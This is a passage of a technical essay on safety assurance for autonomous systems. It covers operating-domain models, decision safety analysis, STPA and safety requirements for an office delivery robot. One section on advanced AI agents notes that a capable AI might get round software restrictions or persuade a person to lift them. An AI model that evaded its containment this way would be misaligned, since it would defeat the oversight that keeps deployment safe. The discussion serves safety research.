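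ISO 34503 organises the detail more formally. It divides an ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic, and then into narrower attributes. A developer who includes a broad attribute also includes everything listed beneath it. If a car can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, the developer must say so, because "rain" would include a downpour. Likewise, a developer who includes a zone includes everything in it that they have not explicitly excluded.

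This rule would be useful in SACE. An ODM that simply listed "doors" would commit the engineers to covering glass doors, revolving doors and doors that close by themselves, so they would have reason to investigate these cases or exclude them. The rule does not cover types of door missing from the taxonomy, although ISO allows developers to add them.

Attributes can also depend on each other. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. An ODM for the robot might allow a higher speed in empty corridors than in crowded ones. Listing separate permitted ranges for speed and crowding would not show how the speed limit depends on crowding.

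Adding detail to an ODM quickly makes the analysis larger. An ODM with ten features, each with four possible values, has 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. An engineer who spent one minute on each would need about 17,500 hours, or roughly 11 working years. An eleventh such feature would raise the total to 4,194,304.

These combinations describe scenes, and there are even more scenarios. Suppose three of the ten features, such as a person's position, can change during an encounter. Each starting scene could then lead to 4^3, or 64, next scenes, which gives about 67 million two-step sequences. Many would be impossible or equivalent for safety purposes, but engineers need reasons to discard them.

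Engineers can reduce the number of cases by considering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are only 720 cases. Engineers would find that a translucent door is a problem in low sunlight, but they could miss a danger that requires a translucent door, low sunlight and a child together. They can also group similar scenarios by using ranges, such as "a person approaches at between 1 and 2 metres per second". Grouping works only if the robot behaves similarly across the range, and someone running at 4 metres per second would still fall outside it.

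More combinations of features would not help if the list omitted an important one. Hawkins and colleagues warn engineers to consider "non-mission interactions", encounters unrelated to the system's task. An engineer who went through a robot's delivery step by step would think of the person who loads the package, the corridor and the recipient, but not of a cleaner's cable across the floor, an evacuation during a fire alarm, or a tired visitor who sits on the robot. A better way to find these cases is to start from the building and ask what else happens there.

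### The Stage 1 argument

The first stage ends with an argument that the operating context is an adequate basis for the safety case. Slightly reworded, its pattern is:

- G1.1: The operating context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation.
  - G1.2: The ODM correctly defines where the system can safely use its autonomous capabilities.
    - G1.5: The ODM covers every element of the domain that may affect safety.
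      - Evidence: the ODM validation report.
    - G1.3: The ODM specifies each element in appropriate detail.
      - Evidence: the ODM itself.
  - G1.4: The engineers have completely and correctly identified the relevant operating scenarios.
    - Evidence: the operating scenarios validation report.

Engineers make a separate G1.3 claim for every relevant element, so the robot's argument would have one for doors, another for lighting, and so on.

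The ODM alone is not enough evidence for G1.3. It can show that engineers recorded the material of each door, but not that this was the right amount of detail. SACE elsewhere requires the validation report to check the level of detail, so the report should also be evidence for G1.3.

G1.2 has a different problem. Hawkins and colleagues explain it as a claim that the system can safely use its capabilities throughout the ODM, which is close to the main claim, G1, that the system is safe inside its operating context. Nothing produced in the first stage could establish G1.2, because engineers can describe an office well without showing that a robot is safe there. They could avoid this problem by limiting G1.2 to the adequacy of the description and leaving the robot's performance to the main safety argument.

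The word "completely" in G1.1 and G1.4 also conflicts with SACE's own explanation. Hawkins and colleagues say that nobody can list every scenario in detail for a complex, open environment such as an urban street, so they ask for scenarios that are "sufficiently complete and correct". ISO also accepts that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything in the target domain. Read literally, G1.4 is false for a street and probably for a busy office, and a reviewer could refute it by naming one missing scenario. A more defensible claim would be that the unidentified scenarios add only tolerable risk. That would be harder to support, but the rest of the safety case depends on it.

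### Evidence of completeness

SACE suggests validating the scenarios through expert review, simulation and field data. Its July 2026 revision does not specify how to measure completeness or how much would be enough.

Review works best when the reviewers know different things. A facilities manager might point out that the firm holds a family open day every summer, which an expert in robot navigation would have no reason to know. Hawkins and colleagues recommend involving a range of experienced stakeholders and describing the scenarios in a defined format to reduce ambiguity. But reviewers may still miss the same things, especially if they all start from the same list.

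Engineers could use capture–recapture, a method from ecology for counting animals, to estimate how many hazardous encounters a review missed. Suppose two teams list encounters separately. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the encounters, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6, or 50. The teams found 46 between them, so about four are missing. The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that all the encounters were equally easy to find. If both teams found the obvious encounters and missed the strange ones, many more than four could be missing.

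SACE mentions simulation at this stage as a way to help reviewers understand a written scenario. Simulation can also reveal surprising combinations of familiar things, such as a robot and a cleaning trolley that trap each other at a doorway. However, a simulation contains only what its developers put into it. If they left out children, even a million simulated deliveries would not include one. If they made every wall reflect the laser clearly, the simulated robot would never fail to detect a glass wall.

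Field data can reveal things that nobody thought of, so engineers compare records from systems in operation with the list and add whatever is missing. A new robot will have few such records before deployment, and its engineers may have to rely on supervised trials, data from similar machines, or observations of porters with trolleys. Recordings can also omit things that the robot's sensors fail to detect. If its laser does not detect a glass door, its log may show an empty corridor, and engineers would need an independent camera or a human observer to notice the omission.

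A successful trial also leaves uncertainty about how often unlisted scenarios occur. Suppose the engineers finalize their list and then observe 3,000 deliveries, all of which match it. If the deliveries are independent and typical of later use, the engineers can be 95% confident that unlisted scenarios occur in fewer than about one in 1,000 deliveries. At 100 deliveries a day, the robots could still meet an unlisted scenario every ten days on average.

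If new types do appear in the trial, engineers can estimate the chance that the next observation will be another new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If 12 types appeared only once in 3,000 deliveries, the chance that the next delivery brings a new type is about 0.4%. That would mean a new type every two or three days.

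The calculation depends on how finely the engineers divide scenarios into types, and it does not indicate how dangerous the unseen ones are. It also assumes that the future will resemble the trial, so a trial in February would provide little evidence about the summer open day.

The robot may also change how staff behave, for instance once they trust it to stop. *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Complex Systems* (2025), by a Safety-Critical Systems Club working group (SCSWG), addresses this kind of difficulty. The group argues that traditional techniques cannot adequately analyse complex systems because such systems show emergent behaviour, which cannot be explained by examining the individual parts. The guidance describes tools to replace or supplement those techniques throughout a system's life. For SACE, this implies that even a complete list of features would not give engineers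 a complete list of scenarios.

### Systems without a clear boundary

Engineers at least know roughly what an office robot is and where it will go. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a PhD student in York's safety assurance research community, questions whether safety engineering can be applied to advanced AI systems. Long argues that anyone who tries will immediately run into the same hard scientific problems that researchers study in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason and act.

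According to Long, safety assurance begins with a system boundary, which separates the system from its environment. Engineers will overlook risks for which they are responsible if they draw it too narrowly, and will have to address risks they cannot control if they draw it too widely. A safety case also needs a separate boundary for the operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the environmental conditions in which the system should be safe.

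The system boundary and the operating conditions can both be hard to define for a highly capable AI agent. Such an agent might write programs, rent computers and hire contractors. If it starts a program on a rented computer, that program could count as part of the system, but then the boundary would move whenever the agent acts. The program could instead count as part of the environment, but then the developer would be treating the agent's own work as an outside event. The operating conditions are no easier to describe, because a user can type almost anything, whereas a door has a limited number of relevant properties. The agent may also create new conditions by changing its surroundings.

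*Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* applies a related theory, about agents that are part of the environment they reason about, to large language models. It expresses doubt that strong assurances are possible for systems not designed to be formally verifiable, or that such assurances would come in time for a safe rollout.

One possible reply is to divide the problem. *Safety Cases* (2024), a proposal for justifying the safety of advanced AI, has developers first assess whether each subsystem, such as an AI agent combined with a classifier that monitors its outputs, could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself. They then assess how subsystems could cause such an outcome together. This makes a large system easier to analyse, but someone must still decide what belongs to the system. If the agent can create new subsystems, the original division may soon be out of date.

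Another reply is to assess a particular use of the AI model instead of the model in general. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases for frontier AI as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". On that definition, a developer could argue that a model is safe when it summarises documents for one hospital, without internet access or the ability to run programs, without having to show that it is safe everywhere. York's advice to restrict the domain when assurance fails supports this approach.

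This is the more promising reply, but its strength depends on the restrictions. A wall can contain an office robot because the robot cannot remove it. A sufficiently capable AI might find a way around a software restriction, or persuade a person to lift it. The developer would then need evidence that the restrictions hold against the system itself, which is harder than showing that a robot cannot climb stairs. Restrictions also cannot support a claim that the system is safe in unrestricted use. ISO 34503 has a similar limit for cars. It applies mainly to Level 3 and 4 vehicles, which drive themselves only in defined conditions, because a Level 5 vehicle can drive everywhere and so has an unlimited ODD.

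A developer who cannot write an adequate ODM could also treat that failure as a useful result. Without an adequate ODM, G1.1 has no support and the safety case is incomplete, which is a reason not to deploy the system. In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer says that most of the value of safety cases will probably come from clearer thinking, for example about problems that are too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. Clymer also shares Leveson's worry about motivated reasoning. A company that had already decided to release its system might write a vague ODM and proceed with the release.

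## Finding hazardous scenarios by analysing decisions

Once engineers have described where the office robot will work and what it will do there, they look for the ways it could hurt someone. In the second stage of SACE, they record each of these as a hazardous scenario, which combines what the system is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. Hawkins and colleagues give these examples:

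| System | Operating scenario | Environment state | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office robot | Following a planned path | A static object is in the path | Keep the same speed and direction |
| Self-driving car | Approaching a roundabout | A cyclist is on the roundabout, to the car's right | Enter the roundabout |
| Insulin pump | Monitoring a patient's blood sugar | The sugar level rises | Keep the same infusion rate |

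Cars routinely enter roundabouts, and cyclists use them safely. The danger comes from the combination of a car's decision to enter and a cyclist's presence, so engineers cannot simply list forbidden decisions.

The environment state has to be relevant to the decision. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) gives the example of a driverless shuttle at a British roundabout. A cyclist to its right is relevant, but a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind is not, because the pedestrian should not affect what the shuttle does. Analysts can misjudge relevance, for example by also dismissing a car five metres behind the shuttle, which matters a great deal if the shuttle brakes.

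### Understanding and deciding

A robot's software makes many small choices, such as whether a cluster of laser readings represents one object or two. If analysts treated all of these as decisions, they would have too many to analyse. Osborne and colleagues therefore rely on the distinction between understanding ("is there an object in the path?") and deciding ("what am I going to do about it?").

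A practical way to tell them apart is to ask whether the answer could be true or false. "There is an object in the path" could be either, but a decision to slow down can only be wise or unwise in the circumstances. The distinction is harder to apply to a learned system that turns camera images directly into steering commands.

### Decision Safety Analysis

Osborne and colleagues call their method Decision Safety Analysis (DSA), and SACE's second stage follows it closely. They tried it on a real version of the office robot. Their team was developing several small robots to deliver packages in a three-storey university building. A central server allocates the deliveries and a building management system operates the doors and lift, but each robot controls its own movement.

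The analysts first divide the robot's work into use cases, which are descriptions of tasks such as loading a package or travelling to a destination. They also list exceptions that can occur during each task. For travel, these include objects in the path, forbidden zones, doorways and blind corners. They then follow five steps:

1. **Identify the relevant environment variables.** The analysts take these from the ODM. One variable is whether the robot is approaching a blind corner. A wall can create a permanent blind corner, and a bag left beside a desk can create a temporary one.
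2. **Identify the decisions and their options.** The robot can change only its own speed and direction. At a blind corner it can continue at its current speed, continue more slowly, take another route, or stop and wait.
3. **Enumerate the combinations.** The analysts combine each option with the real state of the surroundings and with the belief state, which is what the system takes that state to be.
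4. **Work out the outcomes.** They consider what would happen in the real world in each case, and write up the hazardous cases in the three-part form.
5. **Define mitigations.** They investigate the causes in more detail, then change the design or write safety requirements.

The requirements for blind corners included slowing to 0.25 metres per second and giving audible and visual alerts. The building management system also had to enforce lower speeds near permanent blind corners. That system would have no record of the bag, so the robot itself had to detect temporary blind corners, perhaps by using a depth camera to check whether its view was shorter than usual.

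The analysts work from an activity diagram, a kind of flowchart. A plain diamond marks an understanding point, where the robot needs the answer to a yes/no question such as "Is there a blind corner in the path?" If the answer is yes, the arrow leads to a diamond labelled "DP", for decision point, and then to circles that represent the options. Because the diagram has a definite start and finish, analysts can follow each branch and check that they have considered every decision on it, although they can't use it to find decisions missing from the diagram.

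### DSA and HAZOP-UML

The main alternative Osborne and colleagues considered was HAZOP-UML. HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the process industries of the 1970s. Analysts combine a feature of the system with a guide word to suggest what could go wrong. In a chemical plant, "temperature" and "more" suggest overheating.

Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, applies guide words to diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for describing software and systems. One example is a robotic walker that helps patients stand up. A condition for this task is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition suggests that the patient might try to stand while the robot is in the wrong place, and fall. The task has nine conditions, and six guide words apply to each, giving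 54 possible deviations to consider.

Osborne and colleagues had two main objections to HAZOP-UML. It uses diagrams of use cases and of messages between people and the robot, which don't show decisions explicitly or give analysts clear places to start and finish. It also applies every guide word everywhere, so analysts spend much of their time on harmless deviations. DSA reverses the order, so analysts first identify which decisions could have hazardous outcomes and then apply HAZOP only to the points in the diagram that could contribute to those outcomes.

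To test this approach, Osborne and colleagues analysed their delivery robots with DSA followed by the targeted HAZOP, and obtained 32 safety requirements. Three applied to the building management system and the rest to the robots. They then carried out a full HAZOP-UML analysis of every logical point in the activity diagrams. This analysis was 834 lines long and took a lot of time, but produced no further requirements for the robots.

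This result is encouraging but weak evidence that DSA finds all the important hazards. Both analyses used the same activity diagrams, so a decision missing from the diagrams would be missing from both. The same team also did both analyses, and whoever did the second may have known the results of the first. A stronger test would be to give separate teams the same description of the robot and compare their results with incidents in later trials.

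The paper does not give the hours spent on either analysis. Guiochet's experience with HAZOP-UML was much more favourable. In three robot projects, each analysis took less than half a person-month, and he found no combinatorial explosion. The analyst in the largest project considered 2,520 deviations, but only 152 needed interpretation. DSA may still take less effort, but 834 lines do not make HAZOP-UML impractical.

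DSA has a clearer advantage in how it treats the environment, because it starts with conditions such as bright or dim light. Guiochet acknowledges that his diagrams and tables do not explicitly include these conditions, which might change both the deviations and their consequences.

Osborne and colleagues do not claim that their results generalise. They studied one robot system in a building whose conditions they could largely control, and they found that the analysis depended on clear use cases and a complete ODM. They planned to test the method outdoors, on several robots at once, on simultaneous and consecutive decisions, and on robots that work jointly with people.

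### The decision table

SACE uses a simpler example, in which a robot following its planned path may meet an object. The object is either there or not, the robot's belief state either includes it or not, and the robot has four options, which makes 16 combinations (2 × 2 × 4). The first nine rows below come from the paper, and rows 10 to 16 extend its reasoning.

| Row | Object really there? | Object in belief state? | Decision | Outcome |
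|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Continue at current speed | Collision |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Continue at reduced speed | Less severe collision |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Change path | Safe |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| 5 | Yes | No | Continue at current speed | Collision |
| 6 | Yes | No | Continue at reduced speed | Less severe collision |
| 7 | Yes | No | Change path | "Not possible" |
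| 8 | Yes | No | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| 9 | No | No | Continue at current speed | Safe |
| 10 | No | No | Continue at reduced speed | Safe but slow |
| 11 | No | No | Change path | Safe if the new path is clear |
| 12 | No | No | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| 13 | No | Yes | Continue at current speed | Safe by luck |
| 14 | No | Yes | Continue at reduced speed | Safe by luck |
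| 15 | No | Yes | Change path | Needless detour; safe if the new path is clear |
| 16 | No | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction, or a collision from behind |

In row 13, the robot detects an object that isn't there and then drives straight at it. The two faults cancel out, so an observer would see a perfect delivery. A tester who recorded only collisions would pass this robot, although it might also drive at a real object.

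Row 7 should not be marked impossible, because the robot could miss the object by chance. Hawkins and colleagues define the option as changing path to keep a safe distance from the object, which the robot can't do deliberately if it hasn't detected the object. But it might turn for another reason, such as to take a shorter route. In a similar row for blind corners, Osborne and colleagues record the outcome as safe but "predicated on erroneous understanding". This label is more useful because engineers can see that they still have a fault to fix.

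### Why the belief state is not part of the hazardous scenario

Rows 1 and 5 both end with the robot hitting an object at its current speed, though the robot had detected the object only in row 1. SACE treats these as one hazardous scenario, in which the robot is following its path, an object is in the way and the robot continues at the same speed. Hawkins and colleagues leave belief states out of the scenario because they regard them as "merely hypothesised causes of a failure".

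This makes sense because the harm depends on where the object is and what the robot does, not on whether the robot detected the object. This approach also keeps the list of hazardous scenarios stable during design. If the engineers replace the laser sensor with a camera, the robot may miss different objects for different reasons, but driving into them is just as hazardous.

The belief state still belongs in the analysis because the two causes need different remedies. Row 1 points to a fault in the decision-making, which a better sensor would not fix. Row 5 points to a fault in sensing or understanding. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) covers faults of this second kind separately, including machine learning's tendency to miss objects or report ones that aren't there.

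Some scenarios can look puzzling without the belief state. Row 16, for example, becomes "the path is clear and the robot stops", which sounds harmless. Engineers then have to add whatever makes the stop dangerous, such as a person walking close behind with a heavy trolley.

### How quickly the table grows

Each yes/no variable has four combinations of real state and belief state, so the full table for a single decision point with k variables and four options has 4^k × 4 rows. Two variables give 64 rows, and five give 4,096. The list of hazardous scenarios grows more slowly because it leaves out the belief states. With five variables, there are 2^5 × 4, or 128, combinations of surroundings and decision.

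Osborne and colleagues' example shows how easily this growth becomes unmanageable. Their 14-row table covers a blind corner and a static object, but it has only one column for the real state and one for the belief state. Treating the two variables separately would require 64 rows, including the case where the robot has identified the corner but not the box just beyond it.

DSA limits the work mainly by including only variables relevant to a particular decision. Its users also exclude safe outcomes before the detailed HAZOP, but this does not shorten the table, because they have to work out an outcome before they can call it safe. They could instead consider the variables in pairs, as with the features of the ODM. Five variables form ten pairs with 64 rows each, or 640 rows. As with the ODM features, this risks missing a danger that needs three conditions at once.

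Hawkins and colleagues also consider factors that change the severity of an outcome. They note that the robot might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, and that a wet floor could make a collision worse by reducing the effect of the brakes. The wet floor should also be a separate variable, because it affects what the robot ought to do. If the floor is wet but the robot's belief state records it as dry, the robot may brake too late for an object it has detected correctly.

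### When stopping or doing nothing is hazardous

In the decision table, every row in which the robot stops includes a possible obstruction hazard, although engineers often think of stopping as the safe choice. Osborne and colleagues had described stopping at a real blind corner as "safe but inefficient". SACE's analysis is better, because a stationary robot could block a corridor during an evacuation.

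At the roundabout, the car can enter or it can stop and wait. Suppose it brakes because its belief state includes a cyclist who isn't there. The driver behind does not expect this and may run into the car. Hawkins and colleagues point out that this collision would probably be less severe than hitting a cyclist. Even so, a manufacturer that reduced the risk to cyclists by making its cars stop for anything that might be one could cause many more of these collisions.

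An insulin pump can increase, decrease, maintain or stop the infusion. If the patient's blood sugar rises and the pump maintains the infusion, the sugar may reach an unsafe level even though the pump has measured it correctly. Decreasing the infusion during a spike would be worse, and could be fatal if the patient has other health problems or no clinician notices. Stopping might be right when blood sugar is falling but dangerous when it is rising, so engineers cannot choose one option as the fallback for every situation.

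A table for the pump also needs more than yes-or-no values. If blood sugar can rise, fall or stay steady, there are three real states, three belief states and four options, which makes 36 rows. Even then, the outcome of maintaining the rate depends on how long the pump maintains it. Keeping the same rate may do no harm for five minutes but serious harm over five hours.

### Comparison with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is another way to look for dangerous decisions. The *STPA Handbook* (Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, 2018) explains the method. Analysts first define the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. Finally, they look for the causes of those actions.

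A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which the table applies to the office robot's command to stop.

| How the command is unsafe | Example for the office robot | Rows in the decision table |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No stop command when an object is in the path and the robot is not steering round it | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| The controller gives it | A stop command when the robot is across a fire exit | 4, 8, 12, 16 |
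| The timing or order is wrong | A stop command when the object is already too close | None |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release before a person has finished crossing | None |

The last two examples show the main advantage of STPA, which is that it requires engineers to consider timing and duration for every command. They could add "stop late" to the options in the decision table, but nothing in DSA prompts them to. The handbook describes STPA's four types as provably complete, meaning that no fifth type exists, but analysts can still overlook a context such as the fire exit.

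Like SACE, STPA separates a dangerous action from the belief behind it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its legs deployed and vibrated, and sensors in its feet briefly signalled a touchdown. The computer shut off the engines, and the lander fell to the surface at about 80 km/h. The vibration was within the design limits, and the computer followed its specification. In SACE's form, the hazardous scenario would be that the lander is descending, is still above the surface and shuts off its engines. The cause would be the false belief that it had landed.

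Thomas divides causes more finely than the decision table does, into four classes of scenario. In one, the controller receives correct information but acts unsafely. In another, the information is inadequate. Row 5 could belong to either class, because the laser might pass through a glass door undetected, or the sensor might detect the door and the software might discard the reading as noise. DSA leaves this distinction to the later HAZOP. Thomas's other two classes cover good commands that go wrong on their way to the machine and good commands that the machine fails to follow, such as when its wheels slip. He says his more formal procedure often reveals previously unknown flaws, but has more steps and rules and takes longer to teach.

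DSA is better suited than STPA to following a robot through a building. Guiochet criticises STPA for not modelling scenarios and for representing users as controllers, which he finds an unclear way to describe how people and robots interact. The *STPA Handbook* acknowledges that its control diagrams don't usually show physical or geometric relationships such as how close things are. A blind corner is a geometric problem, so STPA analysts would have to think of it themselves and add it to the context of a command, whereas DSA analysts should find it in the ODM.

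Osborne and colleagues considered STPA but tested DSA only against HAZOP-UML, so their evaluation does not show whether DSA or STPA would find more hazards. A sensible approach for the office robot would be to use DSA first, then apply STPA's questions about timing and duration to each decision DSA identifies.

### Harder cases

The decision table works best when the options are few and distinct, the robot makes only one decision, and everyone else carries on as before, but real encounters often don't meet all these conditions.

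"Stop and wait" covers a continuous range of choices, including stopping too late. A robot that travels at speed v, takes time t to react and slows at a constant rate a has a stopping distance of vt + v²/(2a). At 1 metre per second, with half a second to react and a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1.5 metres. If the object is 1 metre away, the robot hits it, even though the table lists "stop and wait" as free from collision. At 0.75 metres per second, the robot needs about 0.94 metres and stops just short of the object. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, it needs 1.5 metres even at this lower speed and hits the object.

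Changing path has a similar problem. SACE defines this option as a change that maintains a safe distance, so success is part of the definition, and the table has no row for a robot that turns too little. STPA handles this better because analysts following its handbook consider commands that are insufficient, excessive or in the wrong direction. Engineers who use DSA could divide each option where the outcome changes, for example into "stop while there is still room" and "stop when there is not". They would need to know the robot's braking performance, which they may not have settled when they first do the analysis. Osborne and colleagues left defining such limits to later work.

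**Sequences of decisions.** A series of individually reasonable decisions can be dangerous. Suppose an insulin pump increases the dose because blood sugar is high. Insulin takes time to work, so ten minutes later blood sugar is still high and the pump increases the dose again. After several increases, all the insulin takes effect and blood sugar falls dangerously low. Every increase would look acceptable in a table that lists only the current blood sugar level.

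Listing every sequence is rarely practical. Four options at each of five decision points give 4^5, or 1,024, sequences before the analysts consider differences in the surroundings. It is better to add the relevant history to the environment state, for example "the patient has received insulin that has not yet taken effect". SACE's three-part form can include this history, and the *STPA Handbook* explicitly allows previous actions as part of a command's context. The analysts must still recognise which parts of the history matter.

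The table gives one outcome for each row, but a person may change that outcome by reacting to what the system does. If the robot moves left to avoid someone in a corridor, that person may step the same way. At the roundabout, a cyclist who sees the car slow down may assume that it is giving way and pull out just as it accelerates. According to the University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, unexpected behaviour that is not directly hazardous may still provoke another system or a person into doing something hazardous.

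Analysts could add the other person's response as a variable. If a person might stop, continue or step aside, the 16-row table grows to 48 rows. But the response depends on what the person expects the robot to do, which may change as staff get used to the robot. Two robots can also create a problem that appears in neither robot's table. If they meet at a doorway and each follows a rule to wait until the other has passed, they may block it indefinitely. To find this problem, engineers have to analyse both decisions together, which Osborne and colleagues had not yet tried.

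### The Stage 2 argument

Engineers finish the stage by arguing that they have found the hazardous scenarios. Slightly reworded, SACE's pattern is:

- G2.1: The engineers have identified all hazardous scenarios associated with the system's operation.
  - G2.2: They have sufficiently identified the potentially hazardous situations.
    - G2.4: They have correctly analysed the decisions relevant to all operating scenarios.
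      - Evidence: the decision analysis report.
    - G2.5: Their analysis has adequately considered the system's interactions with its environment.
      - Evidence: the decision analysis report.
  - G2.3: Validation of the hazardous scenarios provides confidence that they are adequate.
    - Evidence: the validation report.

G2.1 includes the word "all" because no person is there to handle surprises. For the same reason, *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* calls for more confidence that engineers understand every possible hazardous scenario before operation begins. Hawkins and colleagues soften "all" in their explanation, as they did "completely" in the first stage, and require only that the scenarios be "sufficiently identified".

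The evidence for G2.4 is also insufficient. A reviewer can count the rows in a decision analysis report to confirm that the engineers filled in all 16, but the report doesn't show whether four was the right number of options or whether the outcomes are correct. If the engineers left out "reverse", which could send the robot into someone behind it, the table would still look complete.

The analysis therefore depends heavily on validation. Hawkins and colleagues ask for a check that it included all the relevant agents, ODM elements, decision points and outcomes, and that each scenario is clear enough to support safety requirements. They suggest an independent review by a suitably qualified person, or further analysis such as simulation. Reviewers who start from the same list can miss the same things, so it would be more informative to have a second team apply STPA to the same robot without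 seeing the tables, and then to investigate every hazard that only one team found.

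## The safe operating concept and requirements on decisions

Once engineers have a list of hazardous scenarios, they know which of the office robot's decisions could hurt someone. In the third stage of SACE they write down how the robot must behave instead. Hawkins and colleagues call the result the safe operating concept (SOC). It has three parts:

- the definition of "sufficiently safe", which SACE takes as an input;
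- a set of system-level safety requirements, which state how the system must behave to mitigate the hazardous scenarios; and
- if necessary, one or more reduced operating domains (RODs), which are tighter limits inside the operational domain model (ODM) that apply under stated conditions.

The SOC has to cover difficult conditions and failures as well as ordinary operation. McDermid and colleagues include sudden rainstorms for a car, rough seas for an autonomous ship and failures such as a loss of communications. They also include safe entry to and exit from the ODM, which SACE handles in a later stage.

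### Behaviour at the boundary

SOC requirements describe behaviour at the system's boundary, which an observer could check from outside. For example, an autonomous excavator might topple if the ground gives way or the bucket meets resistance. Hawkins and colleagues require that it never exceed its maximum tilting angle, without referring to hydraulics, sensors or software.

To prevent a car from running into the vehicle ahead, Hawkins and colleagues place a requirement on the whole car, which must keep enough distance to react if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. A requirement on the brakes alone would not be enough, because a car with perfect brakes could still choose to follow too closely or notice the other vehicle too late. The engineers may also not have decided yet whether to solve the problem with stronger brakes, earlier detection or a lower speed, so they derive requirements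 for the brakes once they have a design.

### From a hazardous scenario to a requirement

SACE allows requirements to be written in ordinary language or a more formal notation, as long as they are clear. It suggests the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), a set of sentence templates by Alistair Mavin. The robot requirements below are illustrative.

| Type of requirement | Template | Example for the robot |
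|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous (always applies) | The system shall... | The robot shall travel no faster than 1.5 metres per second. |
| State-driven | While..., the system shall... | While the floor is wet, the robot shall travel no faster than 1.0 metre per second. |
| Event-driven | When..., the system shall... | When the fire alarm sounds, the robot shall move clear of the escape route. |
| Unwanted behaviour | If..., then the system shall... | If the robot can no longer detect objects 2 metres away, then it shall stop and call for help. |
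| Optional feature | Where..., the system shall... | Where the robot has a speaker, it shall sound a warning before it reverses. |

Engineers can combine the keywords for more complex behaviour. Take the scenario in which the robot is following a planned path, a static object is in the path, and the robot keeps the same speed and direction. The operating scenario supplies the "while" clause and the environment state supplies the "when" clause. Forbidding the dangerous decision would then give:

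*While the robot is following a planned path, when an object is in the path, the robot shall not keep the same speed and direction.*

This fits the template but is too weak. A robot that slowed from 1.5 to 1.4 metres per second would comply and still hit the object. The engineers need to describe a safe outcome:

*While the robot is following a planned path, when an object is in the path, the robot shall stop before reaching it or pass at least 0.3 metres to one side.*

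The "when" clause can also be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues define an event-driven requirement as one that applies only when the system detects the triggering event at its boundary. If the engineers wrote "when the robot detects an object", a robot that missed a glass door could drive into it without breaching the requirement. "When an object is in the path" covers that failure because it refers to what is actually in the corridor, not to what the robot has detected. Hawkins and colleagues word their own example this way, requiring the robot to sound a warning when a person is present.

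### The robot's stopping distance

"Stop before reaching it" still leaves open how far ahead the robot must notice something. The following figures are illustrative, and they describe a faster robot with better brakes than the one in the earlier calculation. It travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.5 seconds to respond and slows at 1 metre per second squared. By the same formula, its stopping distance is

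1.5 × 0.5 + 1.5²/(2 × 1) = 0.75 + 1.125 = 1.875 metres.

If the engineers want the robot to stop about 0.6 metres from a person, it must detect the person by the time they are 2.5 metres away. The safe operating concept (SOC) would require the robot to stop at least 0.6 metres short of a person standing 2.5 metres ahead. The 2.5-metre detection range would become a requirement on the sensing subsystem at the next tier.

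On a wet floor, the robot can slow at only 0.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.75 + 2.25 = 3.0 metres to stop. It would hit a person detected 2.5 metres away at a speed of about 0.7 metres per second. The engineers could therefore define a reduced operating domain with a speed limit of 1.0 metre per second on wet floors, which would shorten the stopping distance to 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 metres.

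This limit works only if something detects that the floor is wet. The building management system might have the cleaning schedule, but no record that someone has just spilled a coffee. The robot could detect its wheels slipping, but perhaps only after it had started to brake. If the engineers cannot show that the robot will detect wet floors reliably enough, they could apply the lower limit everywhere. The robot would then take 50 seconds to travel a 50-metre corridor instead of 33.

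The figures are also based on a person who is standing still. On a dry floor the robot takes 2 seconds to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1 metre per second while reading a phone would cover 2 metres in that time, so the robot would have to detect them 3.875 metres away to stop before they met. On a wet floor at the reduced speed, it takes 2.5 seconds to stop and would have to detect them 4.0 metres away. The speed limit therefore more than compensates for the wet floor when the person is standing still, but not quite when they are approaching. A requirement based on the 2.5-metre figure would be inadequate for one of the most common encounters in an office.

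No detection range can help when a person steps out of a doorway 1 metre ahead. To stop in that distance on a dry floor, the robot must already be travelling at no more than 1.0 metre per second. Requirements for doorways and blind corners therefore have to limit the robot's speed before there is anyone to detect.

### Narrower domain, less capability, or both

Engineers often define an ROD for a failure. For example, a driverless shuttle that loses its long-range sensors could take its passengers somewhere safe at a speed low enough for its short-range sensors to be sufficient. Engineers may not learn about such failures until they analyse the design in the sixth stage, so they often have to add or revise RODs then.

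Hawkins and colleagues distinguish three strategies for degraded or unusual conditions. Their example is a self-driving car that enters emergency roadworks on a motorway. The table adds a second example, the office robot after a partial sensor failure.

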